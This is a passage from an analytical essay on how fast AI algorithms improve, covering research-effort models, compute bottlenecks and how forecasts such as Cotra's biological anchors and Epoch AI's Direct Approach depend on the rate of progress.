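The history of solvers is one such case, and it counts against him. Commercial developers of mixed-integer software left proven ideas unused for years, although customers would have paid for faster solvers. Linear programming algorithms became 3,300 times faster just after experts had called the field mature. In both fields, capable people with strong incentives were producing solvers orders of magnitude slower than was possible, even though some of the relevant theory had already been published. If the next AI paradigm develops the same way, its first working versions could be very inefficient and might take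 many years to improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues for abrupt change on other grounds. He often cites human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans developed science and chimpanzees did not. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he also used the first nuclear reactor as an example. The builders added material layer by layer, and for a long time nothing dramatic happened. Once each splitting atom caused slightly more than one other to split, the reaction could sustain its own growth. In both examples a quantity rises gradually while its effects change suddenly, so a smooth curve for compute or efficiency would not rule out sudden changes in what AI can do.

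Christiano responds to the example from evolution by arguing that natural selection did not favour skill with technology in chimpanzees, so large improvements in that skill were easy to find once selection began to favour it. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so they should already have found the easy improvements. This argument is stronger for abilities that developers measure and sell than for those they have not thought to test. The solver record weakens it somewhat, because solver developers also missed easy improvements.

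Byrnes and his critics also disagree about how much compute a new paradigm would need. One commenter argued from the same evidence that if better software alone brings only modest gains, AI systems that automate research will improve themselves slowly until someone builds far more computing capacity. Byrnes doesn't reach this conclusion because he expects the new paradigm to need little compute.

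If the next paradigm resembles the Transformer instead, its advantage will be modest in small experiments and grow with the size of the training run. That would slow its effects, because developers would need time to build larger clusters. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers could overlook such a method, or reject it because it does worse at small scale. If someone then tried it for the first time in a very large training run, its full advantage would appear at once.

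## What moves the curve: time, research effort or compute

A line fitted to efficiency against the date doesn't show what made efficiency rise. Better methods come from researchers who have ideas and test them on computers, and AI companies have been adding both quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, the world's AI computing capacity 3.3-fold a year, and the compute in training runs four- to fivefold. Growth like this can't last, because a company of 5,000 people that tripled its staff every year would employ 1.2 million after five years. Anyone who extends the line that far assumes either that the inputs will keep growing or that progress doesn't depend on them.

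### Explanations that fit the same past

The simplest explanation is a time trend, in which methods improve by a fixed factor each year regardless of spending. The main regressions for image classifiers and language models assume this. A second explanation is accumulated research effort, and a third is compute. Researchers need compute to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Larger final runs can also raise the measured gain by themselves, because some methods save more compute at larger scales.

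These explanations fit the past about equally well because research effort and compute both grew over time, but they lead to different forecasts if either stops growing. The table shows what would happen to a rate of 3× a year if only one driver mattered.

| Driver of better methods | Final training runs stop growing | All compute stops growing | Compute and research staff both stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
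| Time | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| Accumulated work of researchers | 3× | 3× | slows year by year |
| Compute for experiments | 3× | slows year by year | slows year by year |
| Compute for final runs | no further gain | no further gain | no further gain |

When staff numbers level off, progress continues more slowly. A fixed staff adds the same amount of work each year, but that amount is a shrinking share of all the work done so far.

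None of the situations in the table's columns has lasted long enough to settle the question. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, noted that models improved over the recent year without much more training compute. That is evidence against final training runs being the only driver, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when research effort and efficiency rise together, it is harder to separate the effect of current effort from the effect of past progress. If their correlation is ρ, n observations provide only about as much information for this purpose as n × (1 − ρ²) uncorrelated observations. The correlation between US productivity and the number of US researchers is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide about as much information as three years of uncorrelated data.

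Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research effort affects progress. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on US productivity (p = 0.13), but they could rule out that effort had no effect on Stockfish, a chess program with detailed records since 2013 (p = 0.004). They then fitted one model with effort and one without to the first 80% of the Stockfish record, and the remaining 20% was about 16 times as likely under the model with effort. But they measured effort by the number of tests run per day on the project's shared testing platform, which depends on compute as well as people. Contributors may also work harder when progress looks promising, so progress may partly drive effort.

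### The research-effort model

Forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over AI research mostly use a model that economists developed for whole economies. In its simplest form, efficiency A depends on cumulative research effort S:

A = k × S^r

The exponent r is the return to research. Doubling all the effort ever spent multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

| r | Gain when cumulative effort doubles | Gain per year if cumulative effort triples each year | Time for three successive doublings of efficiency if AI does the research |
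|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 1.7× | 2, 4 and 8 years |
| 1 | 2× | 3× | 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69 years |
| 2 | 4× | 9× | 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15 years |

The last column assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI systems. It starts when one more year of research at the current pace would equal all previous research.

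Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the pace of research, but it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before. At r = 0.5, that is four times the work at twice the pace, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress keeps slowing. At r = 1, the work and the pace both double, so progress is exponential. At r = 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much work as the last, so it takes 0.71 times as long. The threshold is therefore r = 1, above which progress keeps accelerating even though nobody adds chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Mathematically, efficiency in the r = 2 example becomes infinite after exactly one year.

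That last number isn't credible. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the model puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, it allows unlimited progress in five minutes, but real experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The general version, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, separates two effects:

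(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

I is current research effort. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a λ below 1 means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The return to research is r = λ/β. If AI does the research and I rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A only if λ is greater than β.

When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the equation holds only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort therefore gives an estimate of r.

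Applying this to AI creates a mismatch, because most estimates of r use the compute needed to train a model rather than to run one.

### Estimates of the return to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
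| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The Stockfish interval is calculated from the standard error of 0.15. Only that estimate uses a detailed history, with 255 observations of efficiency. Each of the others combines one average rate of progress with a count of people who published in the field, so the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions and on which papers count. Dividing growth rates is even riskier. For Stockfish, it gives 0.55/0.23, or 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the detailed history. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25, from this work, as its default value for software.

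For language models, Ho and Whitfill tried two measures of effort. Counting papers gives a central estimate above 1. Their other measure combines OpenAI's compute and staff, which grew at continuous rates of 1.3 and 0.85 a year. They weighted compute by two-thirds, its rough share of research spending, and took 1.1 for the growth of efficiency, which is the familiar 3× a year. Then

r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96,

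almost exactly at the threshold. Neither measure counts ideas from elsewhere. Transformers use residual connections, for example, which owe a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise r, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of companies. The same progress would then have come from less growth in effort.

A faster measured rate of progress also raises r. Epoch AI credits this point to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who noticed that the estimates rely on progress of 3× a year. Ho's best guess is now 10×, and he thinks the correction could raise r several-fold. But r is proportional to the logarithm of the annual factor, so going from 3× to 10× would multiply it by only 2.1, from 0.96 to about 2. Even that increase assumes that inputs grew no faster in the years of 10× progress than in the years of 3× progress.

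But Ho also thinks that all these estimates count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers. Earlier experiments suggested that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year just because training budgets grow. If the 3× estimate includes all of that growth, research accounts for only about 1.8× a year, and r falls from 0.96 to 0.53. It is not known how much of the growth the estimate includes, so these lower figures are closer to a worst case than a correction.

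After looking into the question, Ho thought a runaway acceleration was less likely than he had before, but he still gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. One reason he didn't rule it out is that better training data may drive much of the progress. If so, AI systems might keep improving the data without larger training runs, for instance by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning.

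### Compute as a bottleneck on discovery

Automating research increases the supply of labour without increasing the supply of chips. If the two are imperfect substitutes, much of the extra labour goes to waste. In the simplest formula of this kind, with the weights Ho and Whitfill use, research effort is proportional to

compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3).

If compute for experiments stays fixed, eight times as many AI researchers then do only twice as much research. The condition becomes r/3 > 1 instead of r > 1. The estimate from company data gives an r/3 of 0.32, and even progress of 10× a year gives only about 0.67. If research cannot progress at all without more compute, no value of r is enough.

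Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. This would explain why companies use so much compute on experiments, and it means that small tests can't replace large ones.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. A fixed stock of chips could therefore run more and more experiments as methods improve. I think this answers the objection for experiments that only have to reach a given level of capability.

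It doesn't when an experiment has to use as many operations as the real run, which happens when researchers are testing how a method behaves at that scale.

The evidence on how well labour replaces compute is poor. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what the teams discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

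### Task length under a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (November 2025), models the extreme case of the bottleneck, in which compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. The paper uses this model to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time.

The model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A:

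Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency follows the Jones equation, with compute for experiments, E, in place of research effort:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at r times the growth rate of E. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that this takes only months at current rates. They also assume that companies split compute between experiments and final runs in constant proportions, so that C and E grow at the same rate g. Effective compute then grows at g + r × g, and

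growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + r) × g,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon and OpenAI's compute had both grown at roughly constant rates since about 2019, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

Suppose r = 1 and compute grows fourfold a year. Methods also improve fourfold a year, and the horizon doubles every 7 months, its average pace from 2019 to 2025. If compute growth drops to twofold a year, methods also improve twofold a year, and the doubling time becomes 14 months. If improvement in methods depended only on time instead, methods would still improve fourfold a year, and the doubling time would rise only to 9.3 months.

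To check whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Methods are nearly the same within a family, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model balanced parameters and data. The lines flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and their direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The test concerns only γ, so it provides no evidence that compute drives the discovery of methods, which is the assumption that matters most here.

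The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI can then complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks happens seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. If growth halves when a milestone is six doublings away, the milestone arrives 3.5 years late, or 7 years late if it is twelve doublings away.

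*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress on METR's measure sped up when reasoning models arrived, so the starting point is out of date. Unless compute growth sped up by the same proportion, the ratio between the two growth rates isn't fixed, and the dates from the old trend are probably too late on both paths. Labour could also soften the slowdown. When the researchers add human labour to the model in an appendix, they get the same result only if hiring slows along with compute. They acknowledge that leaving labour out of the main model excludes AI-driven acceleration by assumption. Their estimated delays therefore assume that the bottleneck is real.

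### Methods that reveal themselves at scale

In its August 2026 notes, Forethought argues that larger budgets help researchers find methods as well as exploit them. A new idea usually has to beat an old method that people have tuned for years. If the new idea's advantage grows with compute, a larger experiment makes it easier to see, even when the first implementation is bad. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a clumsy version might beat an LSTM by only 100× instead of 1,000×, and researchers would still notice.

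The implication for progress on a fixed stock of compute is less clear. Progress could be slower than the historical rate, which includes gains that came from scaling. It could also be faster, because much larger runs may open up methods that nobody could have found before. For example, Forethought suggests that automating research after training runs have reached 10³² FLOP might uncover many methods that don't work at 10²⁷. Measurements support the case for slower progress, at least for loss, while the case for faster progress rests on methods nobody has seen and on an analogy with human brains, which are largely scaled-up primate brains but can do much that other primates' brains can't.

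Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to work better at scale. A model has to succeed sometimes for training to have anything to reward, and the performance of small models levels off much lower than that of large ones. But no published curve shows how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

The argument matters for proposals to limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restricting research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a capped run would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. If the compute needed instead halved every 13 months, Forethought's figure for a small fixed budget, the capped run would match only about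 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. *AI 2040* instead proposes letting training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, since the growing runs would keep exposing new methods.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how the gains from better methods can depend on scale, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They caution against treating this dependence as a law, since companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute were fixed, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small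 runs, as some academic groups already do.

### Whether AI-assisted research has bent the curve

AI systems now do a good deal of the programming in AI research, so if r and the bottlenecks allowed it, progress might already be feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, r;
- the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
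- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about 3× a year. They set the last number at 6.5 points, based on the slope of ECI against training compute. The condition then holds if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

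The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic reported in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that its staff estimated that AI sped up their work about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded 9% per point.

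This 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes only people's work, not all of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as older estimates of salaries in training costs suggest, the 9% drops to about 3%. But the 9% is also an average over a period in which the benefit was rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold.

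The threshold depends on the disputed rate of progress. Changing that rate alone, from 3× a year to Ho's 10×, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would reverse the conclusion. But a higher rate for methods also means fewer ECI points for each unit of effective compute. If the best models gain 15 points a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 17% when methods improve 3× a year and 12% when they improve 10×, so 9% falls short at either rate.

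Most of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves, and much of it concerns activity rather than results. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says Mythos Preview beat its human researchers 64% of the time in a comparison of research decisions, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gains lower, at 1.4× to 2×. Writing more code, or using more compute to write it, doesn't necessarily make the compute needed for a given capability fall any faster.

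Anthropic's conclusion is more cautious than these figures might suggest. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is also a self-assessment. A lasting speed-up of 1.5 times would fall short of a doubling but still matter a great deal to a forecast.

METR has measured results more directly, in the public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 quickly. It estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one narrow task, but it is consistent with AI finding the easy improvements quickly and then getting stuck.

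Cunningham and colleagues show how the same thing could happen to AI research as a whole. If training has two necessary parts that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, cutting that part's compute by a factor of 1,000 only roughly halves the total. Some parts, such as chip utilisation, also have a ceiling. AI probably helps most with work that takes little compute to check, such as speeding up a calculation, and least with new architectures, which take compute-heavy runs to judge. The efficiency curve could therefore bend upwards for a while and then flatten, even if r is above 1 for the parts that AI can improve.

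## Forecasts built on the curve and how they have fared

To turn a rate of algorithmic progress into a date, a forecaster needs two more numbers: the growth of training compute and the amount of effective compute that the future system requires. Suppose the system needs R times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor a, effective compute grows by g × a a year, and the wait is

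years = log R/(log g + log a)

For example, suppose the system needs a millionfold rise and compute grows fivefold a year.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Wait for a millionfold rise | Added wait if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 6.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 3× | 15× | 5.1 years | 0.85 years |
| 10× | 50× | 3.5 years | 0.59 years |
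| 50× | 250× | 2.5 years | 0.42 years |

The rate in the last row is 25 times the rate in the first, but the wait is only 2.4 times shorter. This is because the logarithm of 50 is 5.6 times the logarithm of 2, and growth in compute adds the same 0.7 orders of magnitude a year in every row. The rate matters more when compute grows slowly. If compute grew 1.5× a year, the four waits would be 12.6, 9.2, 5.1 and 3.2 years.

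If a forecaster misjudges how much effective compute is required, the forecast date shifts by a fixed time for each factor of ten in the error. If physical compute grows 5× a year and the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the forecaster thinks, the forecast is three years early when algorithmic progress is 2× a year and 15 months early when it is 50×.

### Cotra's biological anchors

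Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this kind as a draft in 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would require by counting the computation behind the human brain in several ways. Epoch AI's guide to the report lists her medians and the weight she gave to each.

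| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
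| All computation in nervous systems over evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to all six figures being much too low.

According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train transformative AI would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of only 1.2× to 1.4× a year. The halving time depended on the anchor, because a lower compute requirement leaves less room for reduction. Cotra also capped the total gain from better methods. Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she put her overall median at 2050.

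Cotra drew mainly on Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, and also on the 13 to 36 months that Paul Christiano took from Katja Grace's older survey. She chose a slower rate than either for three reasons. Both sources covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so the compute needed for one could fall only as a side effect of progress on other tasks. And such a model might need separate advances in areas such as vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers might reasonably adjust it toward faster progress instead.

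Later studies estimated much faster progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the halving time for image classifiers was about nine months, and Ho and colleagues estimated about eight months for language models. Cotra's cautious adjustment explains a little under a third of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale as the gap between 1.3× and 3× a year. The rest was already present in the AlexNet figure, which is only 1.68× a year.

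In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the estimate of algorithmic progress caused most of the error in Cotra's forecast, which he considers about twenty years too late. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later model based on hers, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7× a year, combining 3.6× from compute and 3.0× from algorithms. Both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices but left out the growing length of training runs.

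A rough calculation with the formula supports Alexander. He describes the distance from GPT-3 to the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, crossing it takes about 22 years. Correcting only the growth of compute shortens this to 18 years, and correcting only algorithmic progress shortens it to 13. Correcting both gives 12. (Cotra's own dates were later than 22 years would suggest, mainly because her model has growth slow down over time.)

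Alexander also cites a rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth figures, which he says gives 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. But the rerun also cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the judgement that the models of 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research. Faster growth alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement accounts for the remaining shift to 2030, so the rerun is weaker evidence about the growth rate than it first appears.

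Most later estimates suggest that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too low, but nobody can check her 2050 date because no transformative model exists yet. When Alexander calls the forecast twenty years late, he is comparing it with what people now expect. Cotra herself moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

Alexander thinks the anchors mattered less than critics supposed. The highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, and a version with only the most plausible one gives nearly the same date. He is more sympathetic to an objection from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra had entered algorithmic efficiency as a single value instead of a range. Alexander suspects that a range would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic efficiency. With the single value, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters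 now consider most likely.

The rate isn't always the input that matters most. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, estimated several quantities close to Cotra's inputs. Their forecasts implied a halving time of 1.6 years on ImageNet, shorter than hers, but also that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years. With their inputs, Cotra's model gave a median of about 2090. Hadshar then lengthened their halving time to 2.7 years, to allow for slower progress on general tasks. The results barely changed, although the simple formula would predict a long delay. The likely explanation is that Cotra caps the total gain, and over seventy years even a slow rate can reach the cap.

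### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, from May 2023, estimates the compute requirement from a scaling law instead of from the brain. As a language model's loss falls, its writing becomes harder to tell from a human expert's. The Direct Approach estimates how much compute would be needed before a human judge had to read about as much text as a scientific paper to notice the difference. The estimate depends on a guess about how much more text a person needs than an ideal statistical judge. Epoch AI used a median of 53 times as much, based on a staff poll, and called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

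The model starts from a baseline rate of algorithmic progress, multiplies it by a factor to account for the difference between computer vision and transformative AI, and lowers it as total gains approach a limit. Epoch AI revised the baseline twice in the model's first six months.

| Version | 80% range, orders of magnitude a year | Annual factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 2.2× to 5.6× | Poll of Epoch AI's staff |
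| July 2023 | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6× to 4.5× | Computer vision |
| October 2023 | 0.24 to 0.78 | 1.8× to 6.0× | Computer vision, revised |

These ranges describe progress in computer vision. The multiplier has a median of about 0.66, so Epoch AI assumes that methods for transformative AI improve about two-thirds as fast on a logarithmic scale. With a central baseline of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the adjusted rate is 0.27, or about 1.8× a year. Epoch AI's adjustment is similar to Cotra's but smaller, and it is entered as a distribution. The limit on total gains has a median of about five orders of magnitude.

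The last published version of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gives a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Hadshar reports a median of 2036 for an earlier version in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Little of that seven-year change can have come from the baseline rate, which rose only slightly in October 2023. Epoch AI also raised its forecast for spending growth in that revision. When Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters', the median moved to 2065. Spending growth made the biggest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

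Epoch AI's revision log ends in March 2024 and shows no further change to the rate, so the model still uses a much slower rate than Ho's later best guess of 10× a year. A faster rate would bring the median date forward, but by less than the change in the rate might suggest, because the date also depends on spending and hardware. Epoch AI says the output shows what careful extrapolation would predict, not its authors' overall view.

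### Situational Awareness and the AI Futures models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler calculation in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He put the growth of both compute and algorithmic efficiency at about half an order of magnitude (3.2×) a year each, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. To gauge how much AGI would require, he used the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and argued that another jump of that size could produce AGI by 2027.

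Aschenbrenner's rate is close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, so the step from effective compute to AGI is the more doubtful part of his forecast. Even a perfect measurement of algorithmic progress would not show whether one more jump of that size is enough to reach AGI. He also counted some improvements separately, including reasoning, tools and training on human feedback, and called them "unhobbling". Some newer estimates, such as Ho's 10×, include at least part of these gains, so a forecaster who put 10× into Aschenbrenner's calculation and kept his separate allowance would count that part twice. Aschenbrenner published the essays as a one-off argument, so there are no revised rates to compare.

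Other forecasters don't use a fixed rate. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, Davidson's model and GATE use Cotra's method to set their compute requirement but calculate software progress from research inputs, which grow as AI takes over more research tasks. These models assume a return to research instead of a rate of algorithmic progress, so a faster measured rate in the past can change both the starting speed and the later acceleration.

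The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute that requires. METR's measurements therefore affect the R in the formula, so an apparent change in the pace of AI progress can alter the forecast without any new evidence about algorithms.

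The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the model came out. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. One reason was a switch to a newer version of METR's time horizons. The next update brought the dates only slightly closer. These revisions show how quickly the group responds to evidence, but they show little about its accuracy because the milestone hasn't arrived.

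METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much the group's result depends on the complexity of its model. The simpler version reaches broadly similar conclusions. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, it predicts that by 2035 AI will do more than 99% of AI research and software will be 10³ to 10⁸ times more efficient. Over nine years, those gains average about 2.2× and 7.7× a year. METR names two key uncertainties, the measurement of algorithmic progress and the amount of work AI can automate at a given level of effective compute.

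### Testing the rate separately from the date

A forecast can get the date right with the wrong rate of algorithmic progress if another error cancels it out. The earlier forecaster, who expects a millionfold requirement, fivefold annual growth in compute and algorithmic progress of 2× a year, predicts a wait of six years. If methods actually improve 10× a year but the requirement is 15,625 times larger than the forecaster thought, the wait is still six years. Anyone who judged the forecast by its date would conclude that 2× was a good estimate, and might use it for the next forecast, where the errors may not cancel.

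Conversely, Aschenbrenner's rate could prove accurate even if 2027 passes without AGI. Researchers can test the rate by measuring past models. To test the requirement, the amount of effective compute needed for AGI, they have to find out what a system trained with that much can do. That test also depends on the rate, because the requirement is expressed in terms of an older year's methods.

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and compare it with Cotra's anchors, which assume 2020 methods.

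| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Equivalent compute with 2020 methods | Position among Cotra's anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68× a year (AlexNet rate) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | below the lowest |
| 3× a year | 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | just above the lowest |
| 10× a year | 10³¹ FLOP | a tenth of the short-horizon anchor |

If the resulting model isn't transformative, that counts against the lowest anchor if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, but is no evidence either way at the AlexNet rate. At 10× a year, the short-horizon anchor would be only one order of magnitude away. People who disagree about the rate will therefore also disagree about which forecasts the evidence has already contradicted.

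### Would the AlexNet rate have predicted progress in language models?

A forecaster in 2020 who extended Hernandez and Brown's line would have expected the compute needed for a fixed result to fall about 13-fold by 2025. The central estimates of 3× a year and Ho's 10× a year imply falls of 243-fold and 100,000-fold. By these estimates, the extrapolation was too low by a factor of about 18 or 7,400. The gap looks smaller when measured in years. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, a millionfold rise in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would take 6.5 years at Hernandez and Brown's rate, 5.1 years at 3× and 3.5 years at 10×.

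The later estimates are too uncertain to rule out the old rate of 1.68× a year. The recalculated interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate starts lower, at 1.5× a year. MIRI's range of 16× to 60× for catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025 is much higher, but it comes from trend lines that vary enormously from one capability level to the next.

In any case, the two measure different things. The AlexNet record covers one modest level of accuracy on one image test, while the language-model estimates cover many levels of performance and include gains from better training text and, in some cases, post-training. The language-model estimates may also include gains that came only from larger training budgets.

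The mistake was to treat image classification as representative. A change of pace after 2020 isn't the main reason for the difference, because Ho and colleagues' data cover 2012 to 2023, and most of that period overlaps with the AlexNet record. Their faster estimate is mostly for years that a forecaster in 2020 could already look back on.

Hernandez and Brown's paper also compared the Transformer with an earlier translation system, which works out to a gain of about 3.9× a year. Extending that rate would have given a better forecast for language, close to the later estimates. But it was a single comparison, and nobody in 2020 had a strong reason to prefer it to seven years of data. Choosing it now, because we know the later estimates, would make extrapolation look more reliable than it was.

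A fair way to test the AlexNet line is to check whether the compute needed to match AlexNet kept falling at the same speed, a question forecasters considered in the 2022 tournament. One team simply extended the line and got a 382-fold gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030, as Hadshar records. But forecasters noticed that researchers had sent no new results to the page OpenAI had set up to collect them, and the official record still stood at 44-fold. Attention had moved to very large models, and a trend in a public record can stop when people lose interest in the target, even if the methods for reaching it keep improving.

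### When to extend the line

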